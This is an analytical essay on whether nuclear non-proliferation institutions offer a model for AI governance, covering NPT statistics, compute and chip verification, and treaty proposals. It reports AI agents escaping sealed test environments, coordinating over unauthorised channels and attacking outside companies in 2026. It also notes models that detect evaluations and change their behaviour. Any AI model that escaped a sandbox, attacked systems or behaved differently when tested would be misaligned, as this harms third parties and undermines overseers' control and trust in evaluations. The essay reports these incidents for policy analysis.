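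A simple comparison of members with outsiders can't show whether the treaty makes states less likely to seek the bomb. Suppose there are 100 states, of which 80 have no interest in the bomb and all join the treaty. The other 20 each have a 10 per cent chance a year of starting a weapons programme, whether they join or not, and five of them join. The 85 members then start an average of 0.5 programmes a year, a rate of 0.6 per cent, and the 15 outsiders start 1.5, a rate of 10 per cent. Members look about seventeen times less likely to seek the bomb, although the treaty has had no effect.

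Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this selection problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Of the 13 earlier statistical studies they counted, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Fuhrmann and Lupu treated each country in each year as one observation. They matched treaty members with very similar non-members using a range of variables, including each country's estimated likelihood of ratifying the treaty, and compared how often the two groups sought or acquired nuclear weapons.

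In the imaginary example, good matching would compare the five interested members with the 15 interested outsiders and correctly show no difference. Fuhrmann and Lupu found a large difference in the real data. They estimated that a state at high risk of proliferation had a 6.65 per cent chance of seeking nuclear weapons in a given year outside the treaty and a 1.14 per cent chance inside it. If those risks stayed constant for ten years, such a state would have about a 50 per cent chance of starting a programme outside the treaty and an 11 per cent chance inside it.

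The result depends on whether the matched states were alike. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it, so researchers may pair a member that doesn't want one with a non-member that secretly does. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that they can't measure every relevant factor, but their tests suggest that a missing factor would need quite a large effect to reverse the result. The data are also limited. Weapons programmes are secret, historians disagree about when some began and ended, and so few states have built a bomb that recoding one or two cases can change a finding.

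CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the matter, because countries were not assigned to the treaty at random and nobody can observe a world without it. If a country's membership reassures a neighbour that stays out, the treaty restrains the neighbour too, so comparing the two understates the treaty's effect. Membership may also change how other states respond to a suspected weapons programme. Kaplow (2015) found that the pattern of non-proliferation agreements a state has joined significantly affects whether others take costly action against it for seeking nuclear weapons. The treaty's effect is therefore hard to separate from the effect of the governments that enforce it.

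Individual cases suggest that the treaty attracted states that already had little interest in the bomb, but also restrained others. Sweden had mostly decided against the bomb before it signed, as Betts would expect. In West Germany, powerful politicians wanted to keep the option of building one, and ratification made that option much harder to use. Iraq, Libya and North Korea joined and then pursued weapons, so membership was never a reliable sign that a government had no interest in them. But they had to hide their work, which made it harder to carry out and gave other governments grounds to act when they discovered it. These cases fit CSIS's judgement that the treaty made proliferation harder to do and easier to stop. The size of the effect is much less certain than an estimate with two decimal places implies.

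### Different causes at different stages

Scott Sagan, whom Nuti quotes, wrote that different cases of nuclear restraint may need different explanations. That is true of the agreements as well.

Fear of an arms race led governments to discuss international control in 1945, but it did not produce an agreement, because each side feared the other more than it feared the bomb. In the 1950s, a wide range of states joined the IAEA because it offered them technology and influence. American officials hoped the agency would slow the spread of weapons, but that goal alone would not have attracted as many members.

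Fear and collusion are most useful for explaining the central articles of the NPT. By 1966 both superpowers were vulnerable to nuclear attack, and both wanted to limit the number of states that could use nuclear weapons and to keep West Germany from getting them. Their agreement bound other states only once those states ratified it. American protection made ratification acceptable to Japan and West Germany, and the inspection terms they won made it easier to defend at home. Most other members gave up little enough that weak promises on technology and disarmament were sufficient.

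Shocks did lead to new rules fairly quickly after India's nuclear test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. Both events were far less terrible than Hiroshima, but by then governments had an agency, a treaty and a specific failure to correct, and they could strengthen the rules without first deciding who would give up the bomb.

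## AI chips and models compared with uranium and plutonium as things to inspect

Since 1946, nuclear control has relied on inspectors being able to weigh the material a bomb needs. Artificial intelligence (AI) needs no such material, so anyone who wants to inspect it must first decide what to count.

The AI models behind today's chatbots are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, which involves thousands of specialised chips processing vast amounts of data for weeks or months. The chips are in data centres, industrial buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. "Compute" means both this computing work, measured in arithmetic operations, and the chips that do it. After training, the developer deploys the model, which means running it for users on similar chips.

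| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips | Data centres | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Scarce, because making it takes large plants | Scarce, though factories ship millions a year | The largest are few | Scarce until someone copies or publishes them |
| Makers | A small number of states | Three companies at the leading edge in 2023 | Many companies | A few developers for the most capable models |
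| Detectability | Radiation, and traces in dust | No radiation | Size, heat and power demand | Very low, since they are a file |
| Copying | Impossible | Needs an advanced factory | Needs new chips and a new building | Exact and almost free |
| Civilian use | Reactor fuel, mostly at enrichments too low for a bomb | Most uses | Most uses | The same file can serve civilian and military users |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, compares compute with uranium. Both have safe and harmful uses and need heavy investment. Engineers can also measure the quality of both, using enrichment level for uranium and operations per watt for chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. It argues that compute largely determines what a model can do, just as the quantity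 of fissile material influences a bomb's yield.

Few companies make advanced chips, which supports the comparison with uranium and plutonium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that TSMC of Taiwan dominated the most advanced chipmaking in 2023, with Samsung and Intel as its only rivals. That may change because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, though experts disagree about how far behind it is.

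In one important respect, though, a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it can be reused. A centrifuge can enrich one batch of uranium after another, and a chip can train one model after another, producing a new set of weights each time. An inspector who has counted every chip in a country knows how much training the country could do, but not which models it has trained.

### Weights as a product that anyone can copy

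A spy can copy a model's weights as easily as a bomb drawing. An inspector can confirm that a file is the declared model by computing a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. But no measurement can show that the file is the only copy, because copying leaves the original unchanged.

The size of a large model gives some protection against someone copying it out unnoticed. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Sending that over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, so a data centre's operators have a chance to notice if they monitor outgoing traffic. Ansari mentions work on the security of weights that makes a similar point, though it treats size as only a modest advantage.

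Some developers publish their models' weights, which nobody can then recall. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In Hatz's summary, Sastry and colleagues accept that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Inspectors would therefore have their best opportunity before and during training, when a developer needs the most chips under its control.

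### Four claims behind a declaration

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how inspectors might use that opportunity. It is a working paper from the American research organisation RAND and had not been through formal peer review. Baker, Kulp and colleagues adapted a framework from the IAEA and interviewed 18 experts. They cover only large-scale AI, defined as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. A typical rule might require developers to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely.

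To show that it has kept such a rule, a state would have to establish four things:

- It carried out the training and deployment that it declared, in the way it declared.
- The declared models, data and code meet the requirements.
- Its known data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
- It has no undeclared data centres or large collections of chips.

The claims about declared work concern whether a state's declarations are correct, and those about undeclared work concern whether they are complete. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a false training record but a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a state that intended to cheat could hide a data centre and face about a 30 per cent chance of being caught. Inspections in Iraq had the same weakness, because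 inspectors checked the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha but not other buildings there.

### Checking what a state declares

Chips are the easiest thing to check because, like fuel rods, they can be counted individually. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors verify the location and owner of random samples of chips, from the factory until their destruction. This might take little work. If a state declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing, inspectors need to check 230 for a 90 per cent chance of choosing at least one missing chip, according to the IAEA's sampling formula (100,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1,000))). The sample can be this small because the rules concern thousands of chips, so inspectors can tolerate a few losses. But they would need a complete register to sample from, and manufacturers have already sold millions of chips without one.

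Inspectors could also check a chip's location from a distance. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Several servers can narrow the area, though not to a particular building. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would suffice and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as novel and not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive.

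To check a training run, inspectors could repeat parts of it. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data the model processed in between. An inspector runs the recorded data through one saved version and compares the result with the next. Suppose the record has 1,000 segments, 50 of them false. By the same formula, inspectors who repeat 45 random segments have a 90 per cent chance of including a false one. That is only 4.5 per cent of the original work, but for a run on 32,000 chips it would take 1,440 chips the same length of time, so the inspectors would need their own data centre. Ansari adds that nobody has yet proved these methods secure against a developer who fabricates the record.

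Inspectors could check deployment in a similar way, by taking a sample of recorded questions and confirming that the declared model produces the recorded answers, allowing for small variations between runs. But these records may contain users' private data. The method also suits only mass deployment, and Baker and colleagues concede that a powerful model might be dangerous even when its owner runs it on a small scale.

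All these checks on models involve the developer's most valuable secrets. A visitor to an enrichment plant may learn something about its centrifuges, but anyone who obtains a model's weights has the finished product. Baker and colleagues therefore propose a computing facility that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and operate the computers, and the developer's side controls what leaves, so weights and data can go in but only a short result comes out. Japan and the IAEA handle plutonium samples in a similar way at their shared laboratory in Rokkasho.

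### Finding what a state leaves out

At a known data centre, inspectors could draw up a balance like the one for nuclear material:

unaccounted compute = operations the chips performed − operations in the declared work

Power meters and other sensors could be used to estimate how much work the chips did. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 5 per cent error in that estimate would equal the work of 5,000 chips, which is enough to count as large-scale AI. Large reprocessing plants pose the same difficulty. Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors suit only agreements that can tolerate sizeable errors.

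*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tighter check, in which a device hashes all data entering or leaving the data centre and records the time. If inspectors later ask, the operator must show that the declared work matches this traffic. The proposal explicitly excludes undeclared data centres.

The largest data centres are hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), by Haydn Belfield, cites a 960-megawatt Amazon campus, powered by a nuclear plant, that outsiders can detect and monitor. Infrared images can reveal the heat from such sites. But other industries also use a lot of electricity, and Ansari found no published study of how often detection by power use would raise false alarms. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, suppliers' records and visits to suspect sites as supplements to more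 reliable methods, such as tracing chips from the factory.

Ansari compares power monitoring with the IAEA's environmental sampling. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a power meter has to be in place while the chips are running, whereas inspectors could tell from dust at Yongbyon when North Korea had separated plutonium years earlier. After a secret training run, inspectors would have to rely on computer records, the model itself or people who knew about the run.

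### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six "layers". They think each layer, if fully developed, could test all four claims, so inspectors could still use the others if one failed.

| Layer | What it would detect | Readiness | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Work that differs from the declaration, using records that the chip signs electronically | Some features exist, but researchers have broken similar ones | Encryption can protect models, but chip designers may have to disclose designs |
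| Devices that tap the network between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips | The devices handle sensitive traffic, so both sides must examine them |
| Power and other sensors, with repeats of some of the work | Unaccounted operations and false training records | Operators could fit sensors to existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems | Weights, data and code must enter a guarded facility |
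| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that an employee is willing to report | Could start with little preparation | Employees may reveal more than the violation |
| Interviews with staff | Violations that staff reveal by accident or through contradictions | Could start with little preparation | Questions may reach trade secrets unless both sides limit them |
| National intelligence | Violations that spies or intercepted messages reveal | States already do this | The inspected state cannot limit what others collect |

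Engineers might eventually build layers that each work alone, but Baker and colleagues say that states could probably get around the chip features, network devices and sensors until research makes substantial progress. Secure chips could also be expensive. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, about 700 times the IAEA's safeguards budget for 2023. Devices outside the chips avoid that expense, but a precise system might need one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

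The methods that rely on people could begin sooner, because training a leading model has involved many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one would report it. With 50 people, the chance falls to 39 per cent. Real employees don't decide independently, and a government could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal group. That would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence all at once, so these three of the six layers are not fully independent. If AI did more of the engineering, fewer people would know about the project.

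Another difficulty is political, because the methods for inspecting AI that are closest to being ready include questioning staff, which governments never made a routine part of nuclear inspection.

### Which hardware methods exist

Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, sorted 20 methods for governing AI through hardware into four levels of readiness. Governments can already use cloud companies' billing records, electricity meters, trade data and on-site inspections. Location checks and a register of chips need some engineering but no fundamental research. Tamper-resistant operation counters, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches inside chips still need research and development. The most speculative idea is a lock that would let a large training run start only after several governments approved it electronically.

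Even the available methods may work less well between rivals. Under cooperative conditions, researchers' software identified AI training from a computer's activity with 95 per cent accuracy. If training runs are rare, most of the alarms could be false even at that accuracy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 computing jobs are AI training, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind of job correctly. It would flag 19 of the 20 training runs and 49 of the other 980 jobs, so only 28 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

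Ansari's main finding is that the methods a treaty needs most are generally the least developed, with physical inspection the clearest exception. The survey includes one estimate that the necessary chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had begun in 2026, they would have been in wide use between about 2032 and 2034. Chipmaking is concentrated enough that a few governments could require such features in new chips, but Ansari thinks this concentration could erode by 2032 or last until 2036. Both sets of dates are rough, and Ansari's ratings of the methods' readiness are one author's reading of published work.

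Ansari suggests holding the hardware to the standard that the IAEA applies to its seals, which anyone can cut but which show when they have been cut. This is a more realistic aim than unbreakable hardware for chips that the inspected state keeps.

### A threshold that moves

Eight kilograms of plutonium, the IAEA's "significant quantity", will be as useful for a bomb in twenty years as it is today. Critics such as Cochran think the IAEA set that quantity too high, but they are arguing about what the fixed number should be.

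Rules on AI have instead set thresholds based on the number of operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26. But researchers keep finding better training methods, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same ability.

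Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite Anson Ho and colleagues on this point. Ho's team studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That means training became 2.8 times as efficient each year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a model that first took 10^26 operations will later take:

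operations needed after t years = 10^26 ÷ r^t

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | Chips needed for a 90-day run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 9,900 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |

The last column assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and faster chips would lower all its figures. The row for 6 times is just above Ho's range, in case progress has sped up since 2023. At 3 times a year, a model that once needed 10^26 operations needs only slightly more than the European threshold two years later. At 6 times, it needs far less than the threshold, and the 900 chips no longer meet Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale AI. Such a run would also use much less electricity and so be harder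 for inspectors to detect.

Ansari reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, a 16-fold increase every two years. A regulator who wants to cover only the leading models must therefore keep raising the threshold. If the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of ability, the regulator must keep lowering it instead. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10^26 operations, which fits the aim of covering only the leading models.

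Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on compute or ability can last indefinitely. They would use verification to follow the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Governments could gain more time by limiting chip production, at a high cost. This use of verification is more modest than nuclear safeguards, which have relied on the same threshold of a few kilograms for half a century.

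Training compute is also only a partial measure of a model's abilities. A developer can improve a finished model with further training that typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. Models can perform better if they do more computing before they answer. An inspector with a perfect record of the original training run could therefore still underestimate the model.

### Capability has no isotopes

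Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, thinks the nuclear model fails for AI when it comes to inspection. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI capabilities "have no equivalent". A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if it finds no such ability, the testers may just have asked in the wrong way. Rost also cites evidence that leading models, unlike plutonium, can detect when they are being evaluated, with up to 80 per cent accuracy, and adjust their behaviour. Rost argues that judging a very capable model may require abilities like its own, whereas an inspector needs no comparable abilities to count centrifuges.

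Those who favour counting compute reply that inspectors can measure how much goes into a model even if they can't measure the model's abilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, propose a limit on computing operations because it is objective and applies before a dangerous model exists. Expert panels would revise the limit regularly, and could lower it accordingly if a new model matched the previous leader on a broad set of tests with a third of the compute. Hatz reports a similar argument from an earlier paper by Mauricio Baker, who thinks verification could become as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance.

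This reply is sound on verification. Nuclear inspectors also measure a proxy, since stored plutonium is not a bomb. But physics fixes the relation between plutonium and a bomb, while the relation between compute and ability changes every year. The expert panels would have to track that change with the tests that Rost distrusts, and if models underperformed on those tests, the panels would set the limit too high.

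The panels' task is still easier than proving that a particular model has no dangerous ability. They need to estimate how quickly training is becoming more efficient, and they can compare many models, add a safety margin and correct the limit later. Compute is therefore a usable way to choose which training runs to examine closely, but a poor basis for declaring a model safe, because a model trained below the limit may still be dangerous.

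## Whether the nuclear bargain could be repeated for AI

Even if inspectors can count chips, governments still have to agree whose chips they may count and what the owners get in return. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* says that Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, have pointed to the IAEA as a model. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, wants a treaty under which countries inspect one another, according to Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026). More detailed proposals borrow different parts of the nuclear system and would put the burden on different countries.

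### An agency and a chips agreement

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* starts with national law. Developers would notify their government before a very large training run, describe their security, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. An International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common standards and check that countries follow them. It would also spread the benefits of AI, as the IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and inspects it. Belfield leaves on-site inspection until last, and even then inspectors might only examine randomly chosen chips in the largest data centres to see whether anyone had tampered with the chips' monitoring features.

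A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to join. Its parties would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant, much as Article III of the NPT restricts nuclear exports. Few governments would have to take part, because the key suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiled chips would soon fall behind newer ones. If new chips did twice as much work per unit of electricity every two years, a country that went four years without imports would need four times as much electricity as its competitors for the same training run.

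The restriction would affect importers most. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent it, since they buy many advanced chips and had no effective rules on the most capable AI when he wrote. Chip companies would lose some sales. American developers would have to accept outside checks, which is more than the NPT required of American nuclear firms.

Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. He cites the general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger at American export controls and Western fears of Chinese espionage. This would be very different from 1968, when the two main rivals wrote the treaty together and each brought its allies along. Without China, the United States and its allies would restrict themselves while their main competitor trained whatever it could on its own chips.

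Belfield replies that export controls already cut China off from chips, and that his agreement would let it regain access by accepting checks. But China would still depend on its rivals for chips and have to trust them not to stop deliveries again. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan that a rival won't consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead.

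Smugglers would also try to get around the agreement. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American prosecutors dismantled it. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips, enough for what Baker and colleagues call large-scale AI.

### Limited access with shared benefits

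O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal that Hatz summarises, takes its name from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Member countries would regulate their most capable AI at home, share the benefits widely, and together restrict essential supplies to countries that stayed out. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that new technologies may need international control similar in scope to what the Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed. They accept that this would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

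The two ideas would place the burden on different countries. Full international control would take the most advanced AI work away from the United States and China. A club of advanced states would let its members keep their laboratories and ask all other countries to give up building similar ones.

Most other countries have little to give up at present, much like the states without reactors that joined the NPT. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the kind of chips AI needs. Another study estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the world's large-scale AI computing power and China roughly 15 per cent.

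Poorer countries would lose out if the club also stopped developers from publishing model weights. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that published models are one of the main ways for these countries to run AI on their own computers and adapt it to their needs. If the club withheld the models without offering an alternative, users would turn to smuggled chips, foreign cloud companies and unapproved tools, and nobody could supervise their use. But he also reports that researchers used ten training examples to strip the safeguards from models, for less than $0.20. He therefore wants safeguards built into the chips and an international body similar to the IAEA.

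The nuclear precedent gives poorer countries a reason to ask for written commitments that specify how much help they will receive. Article IV of the NPT promised help with peaceful technology without specifying an amount, and the IAEA's uranium bank remained nearly empty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* mentions more definite proposals from a French government commission, which recommended a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries.

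### A ban on superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that is more intelligent than humans, though President Trump now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Inspectors cannot detect superintelligence directly, so a ban would have to rely on a limit they can check, such as the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose for training operations.

A limit like that would reverse the NPT's distribution of burdens. The leading companies and their governments would stop, and countries with no advanced AI would lose only a future option. The leader would also give up more than its rival. If the United States has five times China's computing power and both accept the same maximum for a training run, the United States would lose much of the benefit of its advantage, and China would lose its chance to overtake. In return, each would get some assurance that the other was not building a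 system that might escape control or give its owner a decisive lead.

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on threats instead of a treaty. It argues that neither power will dare to race for dominance if each can attack the other's AI infrastructure, an idea it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Hatz also describes a proposal by Baum and colleagues, who suggest that threats of retaliation could instead protect AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully.

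Unlike mutual assured destruction, which depends on weapons that can survive an attack, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends on data centres remaining vulnerable to one. A government could escape the threat by hiding its data centres or building them underground. Its rival would then have a reason to attack before construction was finished.

| Proposal | Nuclear model | Who would give up most | What they would get |
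|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement | IAEA and NPT | Chip importers, who accept supervision, and developers, who accept outside checks | A continued supply of chips |
| Chips for Peace | Atoms for Peace | Countries that hoped to build their own leading models | A share of the benefits, if they join |
| International control | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | The United States and China | Assurance that no rival controls the most advanced AI |
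| A limit on training | No close model | The leading companies and their governments | Protection from systems that nobody may be able to control |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Mutual assured destruction | Nobody formally, but both powers leave their data centres exposed | A rival that is afraid to race |

### The break-ins of 2026 as a shock

A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, available in Minval Politika's Russian translation, raises several objections to any attempt to apply the nuclear model to AI. One is that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, so politicians have to win support for burdensome rules while the danger remains abstract.

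In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, in a sealed computing environment. The designers thought the agents' task was impossible, according to Gibbons's essay *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, 2026). The agents set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They then found a weakness that let them onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the information they needed.

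Days after OpenAI revealed this, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checked its own logs and found that its models had on three occasions left a test environment and attacked the systems of companies unconnected to the tests. Daalder argues in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that a theoretical danger had become real. The *Foreign Affairs* essay is more doubtful. It grants that these and similar reports from Google and Meta alarmed Washington, but points out that the incidents are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale damage. It concludes, as does Digi24's Romanian summary of it, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, that such incidents alone are unlikely to create the lasting pressure that an oversight system needs.

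That is probably right about public pressure, but governments have tightened nuclear rules after much smaller shocks than Hiroshima, such as India's 1974 test. The break-ins also exposed a specific gap, this time in the security of test environments. Gibbons asks for stricter standards there, but no international body has the authority to set them.

The break-ins also give governments a reason to regulate AI companies at home. India's test and Iraq's secret programme showed what other countries might do, but the failures in July 2026 happened inside leading American companies, and a chips agreement aimed at foreign buyers would not have prevented them. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The incidents support that argument. They also suggest that rivals share an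 interest in preventing such failures, since a Chinese company's agents could break out in the same way and do damage in the United States.

### Companies that build the technology

Governments built the bomb and still control it, but private companies build most advanced AI, and they move faster than governments can regulate. Gibbons compares the heads of these companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Congress can impeach a president, the cabinet can invoke the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas the executives answer to investors. Nuclear states also guard their weapons closely, while AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their products.

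Governments sometimes favour less restraint than companies do. Anthropic lost a contract with the US Department of Defense after it refused to drop limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a designation the courts have found unlawful, according to War on the Rocks.

Nuclear inspection also had to deal with private companies. West Germany's private reactor builders worried about their secrets, and the owners of the Yankee reactor admitted inspectors in 1964. Governments can bind companies by law, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that only five to ten AI companies matter. But companies can also block an agreement. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for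 its trade secrets, and AI companies have at least as much to lose.

Belfield proposes bringing the largest training runs into a joint project led by the United States with its allies and the companies. The companies would give up their independence in the most advanced work, and governments would gain direct control over security. In Hatz's summary, Ord doubts that even such a project could keep its ideas secret for long. Soviet spies got into Los Alamos despite strict security, and he expects that equally strict security today would still leave rivals close behind. A joint project could therefore make its own work safer without gaining much time to solve safety problems before others caught up.

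### A lead that may keep its value

A state that could still destroy its rival after suffering a surprise attack gains little from another thousand warheads. AI may never reach a point where further advances add so little, because a better model can be useful in business, in war and in building the next model. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

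Competition can also undo the benefits of safety research. Hatz describes a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety may increase the total risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Suppose a company would release one system with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Research cuts the risk to 5 per cent per system, so the company releases three in the same period. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster rises to about 14 per cent.

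This is a serious objection to a ban, but a weaker one to an agreement on chips. The superpowers agreed on the NPT because it did not require them to stop building warheads, and they went on building them long after they had enough to destroy each other. Two AI powers could likewise agree to keep the most advanced chips from everyone else while they continued to compete.

Countries that agreed not to develop the most capable AI models would lose more over time. A state that renounced nuclear weapons could still build power stations and sell electricity. If the most capable models become important to every industry, a state that gives up developing them falls further behind each year, unless it can use other countries' models on reliable terms. A promise of shared benefits would therefore matter much more in an AI agreement than Article IV did in the NPT, where most members had other reasons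 to join.

### Few clear limits on use

Many critics, including several whom Hatz reviews, object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of weapon, while AI is a general-purpose technology. The NPT could forbid nuclear explosives and still allow nuclear power and medicine. But the same AI model can help a company repair its software and help a criminal attack it.

The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less clear than this objection suggests, since governments have argued about Iran's enrichment plants for more than twenty years. Still, the NPT's drafters could name a specific object, the nuclear weapon, that nobody needed for civilian life.

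Belfield tries to keep an AI agreement narrow by applying it only to the largest training runs. He and his co-authors estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips, so the rules would not affect phones, cars or ordinary computers. This would spare most of the economy but restrict the models that companies and armed forces want most. It would also not cover changes people make to a model after its release. Gomes points out that these changes can be dangerous and need very little computing.

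### A flattering picture of the nuclear record

According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay in Minval Politika's translation, admirers of the nuclear system credit its institutions with restraint that had other causes. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under strong pressure from the United States, which offered them protection and access to its market and threatened to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland balked at the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to build the bomb, could withstand the pressure, and succeeded.

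The essay also attributes the absence of nuclear war partly to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officers planned an invasion without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear forces on the island, and a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo.

One of its examples, that Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's nuclear programme, is too simple. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but inspectors uncovered a large secret enrichment programme ten years later. In that case, force failed to stop a determined government, as inspection had.

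Against the charge that the IAEA has failed, Belfield writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring compliance. But an agency can check declared plants competently without being the reason states do not want a bomb, so copying the agency alone would not reproduce their restraint. South Korea and Taiwan gave up the bomb in exchange for American protection. A government that gave up advanced AI would want something comparable, perhaps guaranteed use of an ally's models and help against attacks carried out with AI.

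### What companies and governments have accepted

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

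A few days earlier, after President Xi Jinping visited Trump in Washington, the American and Chinese governments had announced a dialogue on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to have a channel for communicating about incidents.

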